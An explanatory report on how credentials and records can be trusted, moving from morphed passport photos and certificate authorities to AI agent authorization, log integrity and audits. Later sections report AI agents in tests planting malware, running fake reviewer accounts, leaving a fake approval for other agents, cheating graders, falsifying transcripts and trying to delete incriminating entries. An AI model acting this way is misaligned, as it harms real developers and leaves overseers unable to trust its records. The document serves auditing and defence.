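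At the end of the procedure, the agency rejects the application, keeps the documents as possible evidence of fraud, and asks for a new trusted photograph. If the applicant can travel to a secure site, staff there take the picture live. An honest applicant can clear up a false alarm this way, but has to make the trip and wait longer.

At a border, the officer sends the traveller to a second inspection and compares scars, moles and ear shape in the passport photograph and the live one. None of these is conclusive, since a scar may be newer than the passport and make-up can hide a mole. If the passport holds fingerprints or iris images, the officer can check those too. They are harder to manipulate because officials often collect them in person.

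The officer also takes a fresh, high-quality photograph. Call the passport photograph M, the gate's picture X and the fresh one Y. For an honest traveller, the recognition scores should follow the order

s(M, X) < s(M, Y) < s(X, Y),

because Y is a better picture than X, and X and Y were both taken that day. If s(M, Y) is still far below the usual score for two pictures of one person, and the passport is fairly new, M may be a morph. With an old passport the same low score might only reflect ageing.

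### How well people spot morphs

Several of these steps rely on a person's judgement, and most people are poor at detecting morphs. Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, tested border guards, passport case handlers, document examiners and other professionals from more than 40 countries. They measured accuracy as the average of the success rates on morphs and on genuine photographs, so guessing would score 50%.

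Professionals averaged 64% accuracy at detecting morphs when they had a trusted photograph for comparison (469 people) and 59% when they had only the suspect photograph (410 people). Individual scores in the comparison test ranged from 20% to 99.5%. Specialists in face comparison did best, averaging 73%, and 12 of the 44 scored above 90%. Case handlers, who decide on passport and visa applications, averaged 63%, and about a quarter of them scored below 50%. The 103 students tested averaged 57%.

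Years of training in face comparison or document examination made no significant difference, but practice on morphs appeared to help. In the comparison test, average accuracy rose from 58% on the first hundred pairs to 69% on the fourth hundred. Participants saw their scores between rounds, which may have contributed. Accuracy did not clearly improve in the single-photograph test. In *Detecting morphed passport photos*, Robertson, Mungall and colleagues (2018) also found that training helps and that people differ widely in ability. An agency might therefore gain more by using a test to choose its reviewers than by giving everyone the same course.

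The better algorithms did well on the same images. One D-MAD program caught every digital morph and wrongly flagged 4% of unmorphed pairs. Another flagged every pair, so buying software doesn't guarantee an improvement. The algorithms' advantage over people was smaller for single photographs. One S-MAD program beat the human average on digital images only by wrongly flagging 77% of the unmorphed ones.

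Going by these figures, an average examiner would add little as the second test in the renewal example. On digital images in the comparison test, the professionals missed 39% of morphs and flagged 37% of genuine photographs. Applied to the 10,071 alarms, those rates would leave about 3,700 alarms, of which only 44, or 1.2%, would be real morphs.

The test conditions differed from daily work in ways that could have made the result better or worse. About half the images were morphs, and the participants knew what they were looking for. Godage and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 28 people who didn't know about morphing accepted 68% of evenly blended morphs as a match. But a participant in an online test has less reason to be careful than an officer holding a real passport, and can't question the traveller.

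### Taking the photograph under the issuer's control

*Trusted capture* means that the issuer controls how the photograph is taken instead of accepting one from the applicant. The most secure form is attended enrolment, in which an official watches as the applicant is photographed. Ngan and Grother suggest using certified photographers in places such as town halls and post offices to spare applicants a long journey. These photographers need training and vetting, and must send the picture straight to the issuer.

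An unattended booth can do the same job less reliably. It has to protect the image against tampering, block file uploads, and detect anyone holding up a morph on a tablet. A secured phone app has the additional risk that someone bypasses the camera and feeds a false image into the software.

Germany made this change on 1 May 2025, when its passport and identity card offices stopped accepting paper photographs, according to the Federal Ministry of the Interior. Applicants can have a picture taken at the office, if it has the equipment, or go to a photographer. The photographer uploads the picture to a secure cloud service and gives the customer a printed code, which the office uses to retrieve it.

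The photographer's route was a compromise made because photographers' associations intervened, according to ICAO's *Deployment of live enrollment of facial images in Germany* (2025), a presentation by the interior ministry. Photographers identify themselves with an electronic ID and encrypt the images they upload. The state-owned printer Bundesdruckerei developed a capture system called PointID for pictures taken on the premises, and the federal government supplies it to municipalities for free.

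Germany issues around 14 million identity documents a year through about 11,000 municipalities, and the ministry expected about 9,000 PointID systems to be in place by the end of 2025. DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers of commerce, puts the budget at 171 million euros for about 10,000 devices, or about 17,000 euros each. DIHK represents businesses that compete with the state's system, so it has an interest in the cost. The City of Dresden says applicants pay six euros per document for a photo taken at the office.

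The rollout was uneven. The first devices arrived late and were not good enough, some municipalities had no IT staff, and the ministry had no central list of offices to send the machines to. According to a Bundestag paper, some municipalities consider PointID unsuitable for children under six or shorter than 120 centimetres and send them to a photographer. In June 2025, a month after the rules took effect, none of the cloud services had completed certification, as heise online reported in *E-Passport Transfer to offer photo studios secure transfer of passport photos* (2025).

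Encryption protects a passport photo between the studio and the office, but a morph uploaded by the photographer will still arrive intact. Compulsory digital transmission therefore can't guarantee that no morphed photograph reaches an official document, although DIHK maintains that it "ensures" this. Fraunhofer IGD's *Digital Passport Photos Offer Better Protection* lists untrustworthy service providers and human error in public offices as remaining weaknesses. (The institute develops morph detection software, so it too has a stake.) The new rules still make the fraud harder, because an applicant now has to enlist or deceive a registered photographer, whom investigators can trace.

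Supervised capture can establish that the photograph shows the person who sat in front of the camera, but officials still have to check other records to confirm that this person is entitled to the name on the application.

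## Genuine credentials issued on false grounds

The issuer of a digital credential must also decide who is entitled to it. An applicant proves a claim to the issuer once, the issuer signs a statement of that claim, and after that everyone else checks only the signature.

### One check, many visits

A website's certificate is the most common example. The operator of example.com generates a key pair and sends the public key to a *certificate authority* (CA), an organisation that browser makers trust. The CA sets a task that only someone who controls the domain should be able to do, such as publishing a random string at a particular address on the site. If the string appears, the CA signs a short file that binds the name example.com to the public key until an expiry date.

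When a visitor arrives, the browser checks that the certificate has a valid signature from a CA on its list, names the right site and hasn't expired. It also checks that the site holds the matching private key. The browser doesn't repeat the CA's test, and couldn't, since the operator may have taken the random string down months ago. Millions of visits therefore rely on a single check by the CA, whether or not it was done carefully.

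A German passport needs Germany's signature, so a lax office in another country can't issue one. Most CAs, by contrast, can issue a certificate for any domain, so a website's security depends on all of them, not only on the one its owner chose. If a browser trusts 100 CAs and each independently has a 0.1% chance per year of wrongly issuing a certificate for a well-known site, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

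### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into the systems that issued its certificates and used them to sign certificates that the domains' owners had not requested. The security firm Fox-IT, which investigated the breach, identified 531 of these certificates, including one that covered every address under google.com.

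Anyone who held the private key for that certificate and could redirect a victim's traffic could pose as Gmail and read the victim's password and mail. Browsers often check with a CA whether it has withdrawn a certificate. Fox-IT found records of these queries for the Google certificate from roughly 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it could find and did not tell the public. It missed the Google certificate, which was discovered only in late August, when an Iranian user reported that Chrome had rejected it. Chrome had a built-in list of the keys allowed to sign certificates for Google's sites, and DigiNotar's was not on it. Chrome could therefore check the certificate against a second reference, while other browsers had only DigiNotar's signature, which was valid.

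DigiNotar couldn't list everything it had signed because its records were incomplete. Its status service had returned "good" for any certificate it had not revoked, including ones missing from its records. The company eventually had to make the service reject every serial number it didn't recognise. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, which also disabled the certificates it had issued properly, and the company went bankrupt that September.

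The intruder at DigiNotar bypassed the issuer's staff, whereas an applicant who submits a morphed photo has to deceive the staff who review the application. A browser can't distinguish a certificate obtained by deceiving staff from one obtained by bypassing them.

### A public list of certificates

In 2011 outsiders had no systematic way to see what a certificate authority had signed. *Certificate Transparency*, a 2013 specification by Google engineers Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper, describes a system that puts certificates on a public record.

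Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends a near-final copy to several public logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a set time, traditionally 24 hours. The CA puts the timestamps into the finished certificate. Chrome and Safari have rejected new certificates without enough of them since 2018, and Firefox began to do so in 2025. Domain owners, or companies they pay, watch the logs for certificates for their domains. An owner who finds one they didn't request can ask the CA to revoke it.

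The logs would be of little use if their operators could quietly delete entries, so each log arranges its entries in a *Merkle tree*. It hashes every certificate, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. With four certificates, whose hashes are h₁ to h₄,

root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄)).

The operator proves that the third certificate is in the log by supplying h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). Anyone with the certificate can compute h₃, combine it with these two values and compare the result with the root, which the operator has signed. The proof needs one hash per level of the tree, so a log of a billion certificates needs only 30 hashes per proof, which take up less than a kilobyte. A similar proof shows that today's tree contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. An operator could still show different trees to different people, but those people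 would discover this if they compared roots.

None of this tests whether a certificate should have been issued. A log accepts any certificate that leads back to a CA it recognises, and by then the CA has finished whatever checks it makes. Under today's rules, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to put the google.com certificate in public logs, or Chrome would have rejected it. Google could have found it there within a day or two. Until then, the certificate would have worked in any browser without Google's built-in list. Some browsers would have kept accepting it even after DigiNotar revoked it, because they don't reliably check for revocation.

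Someone also has to be watching for such certificates. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service run by the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare runs its own monitoring service but only found out in September 2025, from a post on a mailing list. Cloudflare reported no evidence of misuse, and Fina said the certificates were issued for internal testing.

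Domain owners can try to prevent certificates from being wrongly issued by publishing a list of the CAs allowed to issue them for their domains. Every CA must check this list before signing a certificate. This stops honest mistakes, but an intruder who controls a CA's issuing system can skip the check.

### Identities and permissions for AI agents

An AI agent that reads a firm's files and sends email for an employee needs credentials too. The systems it calls must be able to identify the agent, the person it is acting for and what that person has allowed.

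Six engineers from companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta have proposed a way to provide them. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply existing protocols rather than defining new ones. It is a draft within the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. One of the engineers explains the choice in IDPro's *Assembly Required*, saying that proposals for agent identity kept reinventing token formats and credential lifecycles that other software already used at a very large scale. The draft therefore treats an agent as a *workload*, the industry's term for a running program that needs its own identity. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), a separate draft from Huawei, starts from the same family of workload standards.

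For permissions, the proposal relies on OAuth, the system used when, for example, a user lets an app read a calendar. The app sends the user to an *authorization server*, where the user signs in and approves the request. The server records the permission as a *grant* and gives the app an access token. The app then shows the token to the calendar service, which checks it without asking the user again.

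In the IETF (2026) draft, the agent takes the place of the app. The service it calls authenticates the agent, then decides whether it has permission. If the agent is acting for someone, that person has to delegate authority to it, and their details are used in the decision and recorded in the audit trail.

This identifies the caller much better than a shared password would, but it doesn't show that the agent is doing what the person wanted. *AI Identity* pointed out that an agent following an adversary's instructions can hold a correctly signed token. The grant may also be broader than the person realised, or the approval may never have reached the authorization server.

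### An approval in the wrong log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) works through a case of the last kind. Its records are invented for teaching, so it provides no measurements, but it shows how much depends on where an approval is stored.

A firm has an agent that reads a folder of legal documents, summarises them and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Its written policy, P-7, is more exact. Every email with an attachment sent outside the firm must be covered by a grant from the authorization server. A signed-in person must have approved the grant beforehand, and it must name the recipient and the hash of the attachment. The agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway each keep a log.

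| | Email tx-19 | Email tx-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's log | Names grant g-5531 | Contains a confirmation from the chat interface, but names no grant |
| Authorization server's log | User approved g-5531 for this recipient and attachment | Holds no grant that covers the email |
| Mail gateway's log | Delivered four seconds after the approval, with a matching hash | Delivered to press@example.net, with a hash matching the agent's log |
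| Result | Meets P-7 | Violates P-7 |

For tx-23, the agent's log establishes only that the agent's chat interface recorded a confirmation under the user's account, though someone who read only the log might think the user had approved both emails. The user may have clicked "yes" to something else, or a fault may have produced the entry without any click. A later version of the IETF draft, which Zhao quotes, states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a grant from the authorization server.

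Zhao also proves a general result for policies that require a person's approval when only the agent's side records approvals. Consider two histories of the same month. In one, a person approved every email. In the other, one email was never approved, but the agent's log contains a confirmation for it anyway. The records are identical, so any rule based on them must return the same verdict in both cases, and either "policy met" or "policy broken" would be wrong in one of them. A rule that is never wrong must therefore return "undecidable", however well the agent's log is signed.

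The verdict on tx-23 can be definite because P-7 requires an entry in a log that the agent doesn't write. The verdict holds only if that log is complete for the period. For another email in the example, tx-31, the firm had lost an hour of the server's log in a storage migration, so the missing grant proved nothing.

The details in the grant matter as much as its location. A grant that said only "this agent may send email" would have covered tx-23, while one that names a recipient and a file hash doesn't cover a different address or an altered file. The IETF draft's minimum list of audit fields includes the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. Zhao recommends adding those details.

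Zhao warns that making a person approve each email separately could encourage people to click through without reading. P-7 lets one grant list several documents for one recipient, so a person can approve a batch at once. The approval can still be checked because the list is fixed in advance.

Even a properly bound grant can rest on false grounds. For example, the agent might tell a lawyer that an attachment is the public summary when it is the full file. The lawyer approves, the grant names the right recipient and hash, and all three logs agree. As Zhao acknowledges, neither kind of record shows what the approver understood. To discover that the description was false, the lawyer would have to open the file.

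In the example, comparing the logs exposes tx-23 only after the press has received it, just as Certificate Transparency exposes a false certificate that is already in use. Zhao suggests having the gateway check for a grant before it delivers anything. That would have stopped tx-23, but it would also delay legitimate email whenever the authorization server was down.

### Reputation as a credential

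Open-source projects rely heavily on contributors' records, a credential that no one signs. Maintainers decide whom to trust with their code partly on evidence such as useful patches, sensible replies and the good opinion of other users. Once a contributor has the right to publish releases, most users check only that a release came from someone with that right.

An attacker acquired such a reputation on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. A volunteer named Lasse Collin had maintained it largely alone for years. In late 2021 an account named Jia Tan began sending small, helpful patches. The following spring, other accounts with hardly any history complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed for a new maintainer. Collin replied that this was an unpaid hobby project, mentioned long-term mental health problems, and wrote that Jia Tan might have a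 bigger role in future.

By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the project's code directly, and first published a release in March 2023. Two releases in February and March 2024 contained a hidden backdoor that would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on certain machines that accept remote logins. Jia Tan had signed both releases, and the signatures were valid.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay and published a warning on 29 March 2024, when the altered versions had reached test editions of several Linux systems but few stable ones. Nobody has publicly established who was behind Jia Tan, or whether the accounts that pressured Collin belonged to the same operation, though many researchers suspect they did.

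The early patches were useful, so anyone who had checked Jia Tan's record would have found it accurate. But the record couldn't establish who Jia Tan was or what the account would do once it had more power. A passport photograph is supposed to be tied to one living person, but an online persona may not be, and one operator may run several.

### Fake reviewers in a government test

The XZ operation took more than two years. In July 2026 an AI agent tried a cruder version in about a day and a half during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced AI models.

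AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of seven models in 122 runs. The task was to solve a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. The instructions did not specifically tell the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, AISI had also given the agent the wrong task instructions. Constantin (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that these instructions ruled out the intended solution, which made the challenge very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules. But AISI notes that agents sometimes behaved the same way with the correct instructions.

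In the most serious run, an agent using Anthropic's model Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that myNetwork, a real open-source network scanner, was connected to the target. It submitted a code change containing hidden malware. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to contribute to, spotted the malware and posted a warning.

The agent replied from its account that the change was harmless. It then agreed from a second account it had also created, under the name of Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026). Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical paper in which the agent's summarised reasoning includes a plan to delay the second account's message "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The agent then used the first account to thank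 the second for its "independent verification". The diagram also shows a fake bot message, left for the next AI agent to read, saying that the change had already been approved.

Demir told Reuters that the replies raised doubts about whether the accusation was fair. Demir ran the code in an isolated environment, had Anthropic's Claude chatbot help assess it, and again concluded that it was malicious, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The project's maintainer rejected the change. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system and shut down all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosted the project, suspended the fake personas.

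Across the test, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs. Seventeen came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The models were running without their usual filters on a very hard task, and AISI cautions that it can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It is also unclear what the agent believed about its targets. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that it wrongly described the real people it was targeting as simulated parts of the exercise.

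A fake reviewer is worth creating because its approval can make a maintainer too confident that a change is clean. Suppose an honest reviewer approves 90% of clean changes and 30% of malicious ones. One approval then triples the odds that a change is clean, and two independent approvals multiply them by nine. An account controlled by the submitter approves whether or not the change is clean, so its approval should not change the odds. A maintainer who mistakes two such accounts for honest reviewers will overestimate those odds by a factor of nine. Demir avoided this error by testing the code instead of counting approvals.

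Several agents also shared one online identity, as two travellers can share a passport with a morphed photo. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and AISI found that later agents did use those accounts.

### False entries in tool registries

Agents also rely on credentials when choosing tools. Many install *skills*, which are packages of instructions and sometimes programs, from public marketplaces. Each listing gives a name, a publisher and a description, and its presence in the marketplace can easily suggest that someone has checked them.

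*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) studies OpenClaw, a popular agent that people run on their own computers, and similar programs. It notes that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious third-party skills in February 2026. By May, the marketplaces offered more than a million skills. Dividing the first number by the second would not give a meaningful rate of malicious skills, because it would treat every unreported skill as safe.

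Skills are also harder to vet than ordinary programs. A skill mostly describes how to reach a goal, and the agent's language model selects the tools at runtime. Pirch and colleagues point out that the same skill can lead to different actions depending on the model, the task and whatever else the agent has read. A reviewer therefore learns less from one harmless test of a skill than from the same test of a conventional program.

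AI agents have also added false entries. Forkast reported that in a test separate from AISI's, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded it, including a security company's scanner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude models in such tests had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

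These cases concern skills and software packages. There is much less evidence about false entries in registries of the agents themselves, which is unsurprising because the main proposals for agent identity are still drafts.

A tool's publisher can also earn trust before misusing it, much as Jia Tan did. In September 2025 the security firm Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, a package that let AI agents send email through the commercial service Postmark. Postmark had not published the package. Its first fifteen versions were harmless, and the next one secretly copied every email to an outside address. A user who had inspected an early version and then installed updates automatically would have had no warning. A mail gateway that checked every recipient against a grant, as Zhao recommends, could have blocked the extra copy, but only if the tool's email had to pass through the gateway.

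## Logs and transcripts that misreport what an AI agent did

A mail gateway can independently record every message an agent sends through it, but when the agent edits a file or runs a program, the only record is often a log or transcript that the agent's own software writes. Graders, monitors and investigators then use that record as their reference for what the agent did.

### How an action becomes an entry

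To run a command, a language model writes a request, known as a *tool call*, and a program called the *harness* carries it out. For example, if the model writes a request to delete old.csv, the harness deletes the file, returns the result to the model and saves an entry in the log. The same program therefore carries out the agent's actions and records them.

The record of an agent's actions can mislead even when nobody intends it to. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept a separate log outside several harnesses and found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, was losing tool calls. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, SWE-agent's records were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. Every entry was true,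 but a reader couldn't see what the model had first tried to do. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

People who run the system can usually edit its logs, and sometimes the agent can too. Pirch and colleagues report that in OpenClaw and similar agents, the model can directly access session logs. Many of these agents run the model's actions, tools and file access with the same privileges, so no protected layer keeps a separate record. Of the four agents the researchers examined, three had no equivalent of an operating system's logging, and the fourth had only a partial one.

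A grader may rely on the transcript to check that an agent solved a task by permitted means. A *monitor*, a program that looks for dangerous behaviour, may read it while the agent is still working. An investigator may read it weeks later, when it is the only remaining record of the run.

### What a hash chain detects

Developers often protect logs with a *hash chain*, which computes a digest for each entry from the entry itself and the digest before it:

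h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th entry, H is a hash function, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. The table shows a chain of three entries with made-up two-character digests. Real digests are much longer.

| Entry | Recorded action | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| e_1 | Opened invoices.csv | H(00, e_1) = 3f |
| e_2 | Deleted backup.zip | H(3f, e_2) = a8 |
| e_3 | Emailed a summary | H(a8, e_3) = 61 |

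If someone later changes the second entry to "Copied backup.zip", a verifier who recomputes the chain gets 0d for that entry instead of the logged a8, which exposes the edit. If the editor also replaces a8 with 0d, the third digest no longer matches, because H(0d, e_3) is 97 and the logged digest is 61.

Someone who edits a hash-chained log could also recompute its hashes. Hashing needs no secret, and recomputing even a long chain takes little time, so the chain reveals a complete rewrite only if someone else has kept a copy of the final hash. That copy would also reveal that entries had been cut from the end, since the shortened chain is still valid on its own.

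Suppose the agent deletes backup.zip and the harness never records it. The log has two entries, "Opened invoices.csv" with the digest 3f and "Emailed a summary" with the digest H(3f, e_3) = c4. Both digests are correct. A saved copy of the final digest doesn't reveal the missing entry, because the final digest was c4 from the start.

A log also passes if its first entry was false when written. Suppose the agent opened payroll.csv, but the harness wrote "Opened invoices.csv" and recorded the other two actions correctly. The resulting log is identical, character for character, to the one in the table, so no calculation on the log can show which file the agent opened.

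### Signatures and outside checkpoints

A signature adds evidence of who wrote an entry. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format in which every record contains the hash of the previous one and can carry a signature made with the agent's private key. An administrator who can edit the stored file but lacks the key can't validly sign a replacement entry. The agent and anyone else who controls its key can, so the signature doesn't protect against false entries from them.

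The format also relies on the agent to report its own gaps. If a crash prevents the agent from writing a record, it must log the gap when it resumes. For privacy, the draft bans raw inputs and outputs from the log, which stores hashes of a tool's parameters instead. An investigator who already has a file can confirm that the agent sent it, but can't learn from the log alone what an unknown file contained. Recovering those contents requires a second archive, which also needs protection.

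An *outside checkpoint* is a copy of the latest digest that another party keeps. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that makes such copies automatically. It groups log entries into batches and computes a Merkle root for each, as Certificate Transparency logs do for certificates. It then chains the batches by computing R_t = H(M_t, R_(t−1)), where M_t is the root of batch t, and publishes each R_t on a public blockchain. In tests, recording added a median of 48 microseconds per event. With batches of 100, publishing the checkpoints for 100,000 events cost $2.30, or about a quarter of a cent per checkpoint.

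Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. Two companies that have already agreed on an auditor may find a transparency log or a timestamping service cheaper and simpler than a public blockchain. The blockchain is for parties in a dispute who never agreed on whom to trust.

A checkpoint protects only the entries made before it. If the system makes a checkpoint every 100 entries, an intruder who takes over the machine just before one could rewrite the last 99 entries, unless copies exist elsewhere. After the takeover, the intruder can also write anything in new entries, and the system will chain and publish them like any others. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the truth of entries written after a takeover.

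Their system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and attempt to show different histories to different people, with no false alarms. These attacks all interfere with events the system has already recorded. The designers list completeness as a "non-goal" because the recorder can't detect an event that never reaches it.

### Why integrity cannot establish completeness

Zhao's argument about approvals also applies to actions missing from a log. Suppose an agent sent three external emails in March, two with proper authorization grants and one without, and its software left the unauthorized one out of the log. Every logged email would have a grant, so the log would appear to support the false claim that every external email the agent sent that month had one.

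The log, and the digests, signatures and outside checkpoints derived from it, would be the same if the agent had sent only the first two emails, so none of them can confirm the claim. Zhao proves this for every case where someone could add an unrecorded violation without changing any independent record that the auditor reads.

The proof generously assumes that the agent and its operators may omit actions from their log but never invent them. If they can also write false entries, the log can't even establish that the actions it lists took place.

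Proving a violation takes less evidence than ruling one out. One email without a grant, such as tx-23, refutes the claim about March, even if other records are missing. To confirm the claim, an auditor needs evidence about every email the agent sent.

A second record can reveal a discrepancy without explaining it. In one of Zhao's invented examples, an agent's log is signed, chained and valid, and lists three external emails with attachments. The mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its software doesn't log, the software may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao classifies the fourth email as "undecidable" until another record shows who sent it.

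Financial auditors test *occurrence*, whether recorded events happened, separately from *completeness*, whether all the events that happened were recorded. A completeness test has to start from a source other than the record being audited. Suppose a gateway lists 10,000 emails and 1% of them are missing from the agent's log. An auditor who picks entries from the agent's log and looks them up at the gateway will never find a missing email, however many entries they check. An auditor who picks 300 random emails from the gateway's list and looks for them in the agent's log has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

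Even then, the auditor has tested only email. An agent that posted the same attachment on a website would leave no trace at the mail gateway. Zhao accepts that comparing records can't rule out an action that bypassed all of them.

### An experiment with 28 false records

Zhao cites an experiment from *Hearsay*, the same study that found SWE-agent's missing requests. In that experiment, a hash chain flagged none of 28 false records, while an outside log flagged all of them.

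Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of aider, a programming harness, and modified aider to falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain was valid in all 28 runs. Any other result would have meant a fault in the chain, because aider computed the digests after deciding what to write. The experiment shows in working software that a hash chain cannot detect falsehoods introduced before the digests are computed.

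A harness has to contact the model and act on the computer, so the researchers recorded both activities with software the harness couldn't control. This outside log contained every request to the model and every reply, along with each program that started and each file that changed. The researchers then compared it with the harness's own record. Events missing from the harness's record were omissions, and entries missing from the outside log were inventions or alterations.

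The researchers call the 28 runs their easiest test because they knew in advance what was false. They also copied other records, made one change to each copy, and ran the program on it without providing the original. The comparison needs a short set of rules for each log format, including exemptions for text that a harness itself may legitimately write.

| Test | False records reported | Honest records wrongly flagged |
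|---|---|---|
| Aider writing falsely as it ran | 28 of 28 | Not measured |
| Runs with a second model, five log formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with exemptions added later |
| Runs with a third model, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The last row is the best evidence because the researchers committed every rule before the first run. For the middle row, they wrote some of the exemptions after reading the records, which makes the low figure hard to interpret. In the last row, the comparison also reported gaps in 15 of the 84 honest records, but those were real requests that SWE-agent had dropped. Finding no false alarms in 84 records is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%.

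People and language models were much worse at detecting alterations when they had only the harness's record. The next table shows how often they judged the 115 altered copies and their 115 originals to be altered. The researchers had refined the alterations until another strong model, shown both versions side by side, couldn't reliably pick the altered one, so cruder changes might be easier to spot.

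| Reader | Altered copies judged altered | Originals judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Omissions were even harder to detect. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 faithful ones, so its rejections were not evidence of an omission. Claude rejected all 14 records with an invented sentence, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted that sentence as the agent's own report every time. A monitor instructed to summarise a log may therefore repeat a falsehood that it would notice if asked whether the log was faithful.

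The outside log can also miss false reports. If a harness gives the model a false test result and writes the same result in its record, the log of model traffic will contain it too. The researchers built this case, and their log of programs exposed it because a failed test leaves a different exit code from a successful one. The program log caught all 11 runs where the harness had a failure to hide and raised no alarm in 14 honest runs. But an exit code shows only whether a program succeeded, so a harness could still misreport details of a run's final tool output, which never goes back to the model.

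An attacker who knows the rules can also look for gaps in them. A language model that had the rules tried to add 100 false entries over two rounds. The original check missed 35, all because of the same gap. A one-line repair made after the first round stopped all 50 attempts in the second. The repaired check wrongly flagged 2 of 21 honest records from one harness, while the original flagged none of them.

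The method also assumes that the operator is honest, because a dishonest one could rewrite the outside log. To check this, Dai and colleagues compared the log with the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls from the runs with the third model, and every call matched. They tested five harnesses on 14 tasks of at most seven minutes each, and all 28 false records came from one harness, aider. Agents that work for days alongside hundreds of others may be much harder to follow.

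Few agents have such a second record. The researchers had a language model review the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. A second model from another company also found none.

### False entries in OpenAI's transcripts

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study risks from AI, then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

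Of about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions, at least 96 (about 7%) contained false records of tool calls. All the cases found were small tests that were easy to recognise, and none involved an agent using a long series of false entries to achieve some further goal.

The 7% could be too low, because the software that searched the transcripts missed some cases the investigators knew about. It also isn't a rate for OpenAI's agents in general, because the investigators had mainly received transcripts of agents that used the message board, a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents in the test.

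Each ExploitGym task required the agents to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Many obtained the data by cheating and tried to disguise this in their transcripts. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would read the transcripts to check how they got the data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the grader never made this check, so the agents didn't need to disguise the cheating.

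The transcripts were already false when written, so a hash chain over them would have been valid. Some agents also aimed to remove earlier entries that showed their cheating, which an outside checkpoint could have exposed. METR saw no agent succeed by 13 July, the end of the period under investigation, but couldn't rule out that one had.

The false entries made the investigators' main evidence less reliable, because one false tool call in a transcript casts doubt on the others. METR notes that a sufficiently skilful falsification might be undetectable. It considered this unlikely, because the investigators would then have expected to also see some cases that were more skilful than the crude tests but short of a perfect deception.

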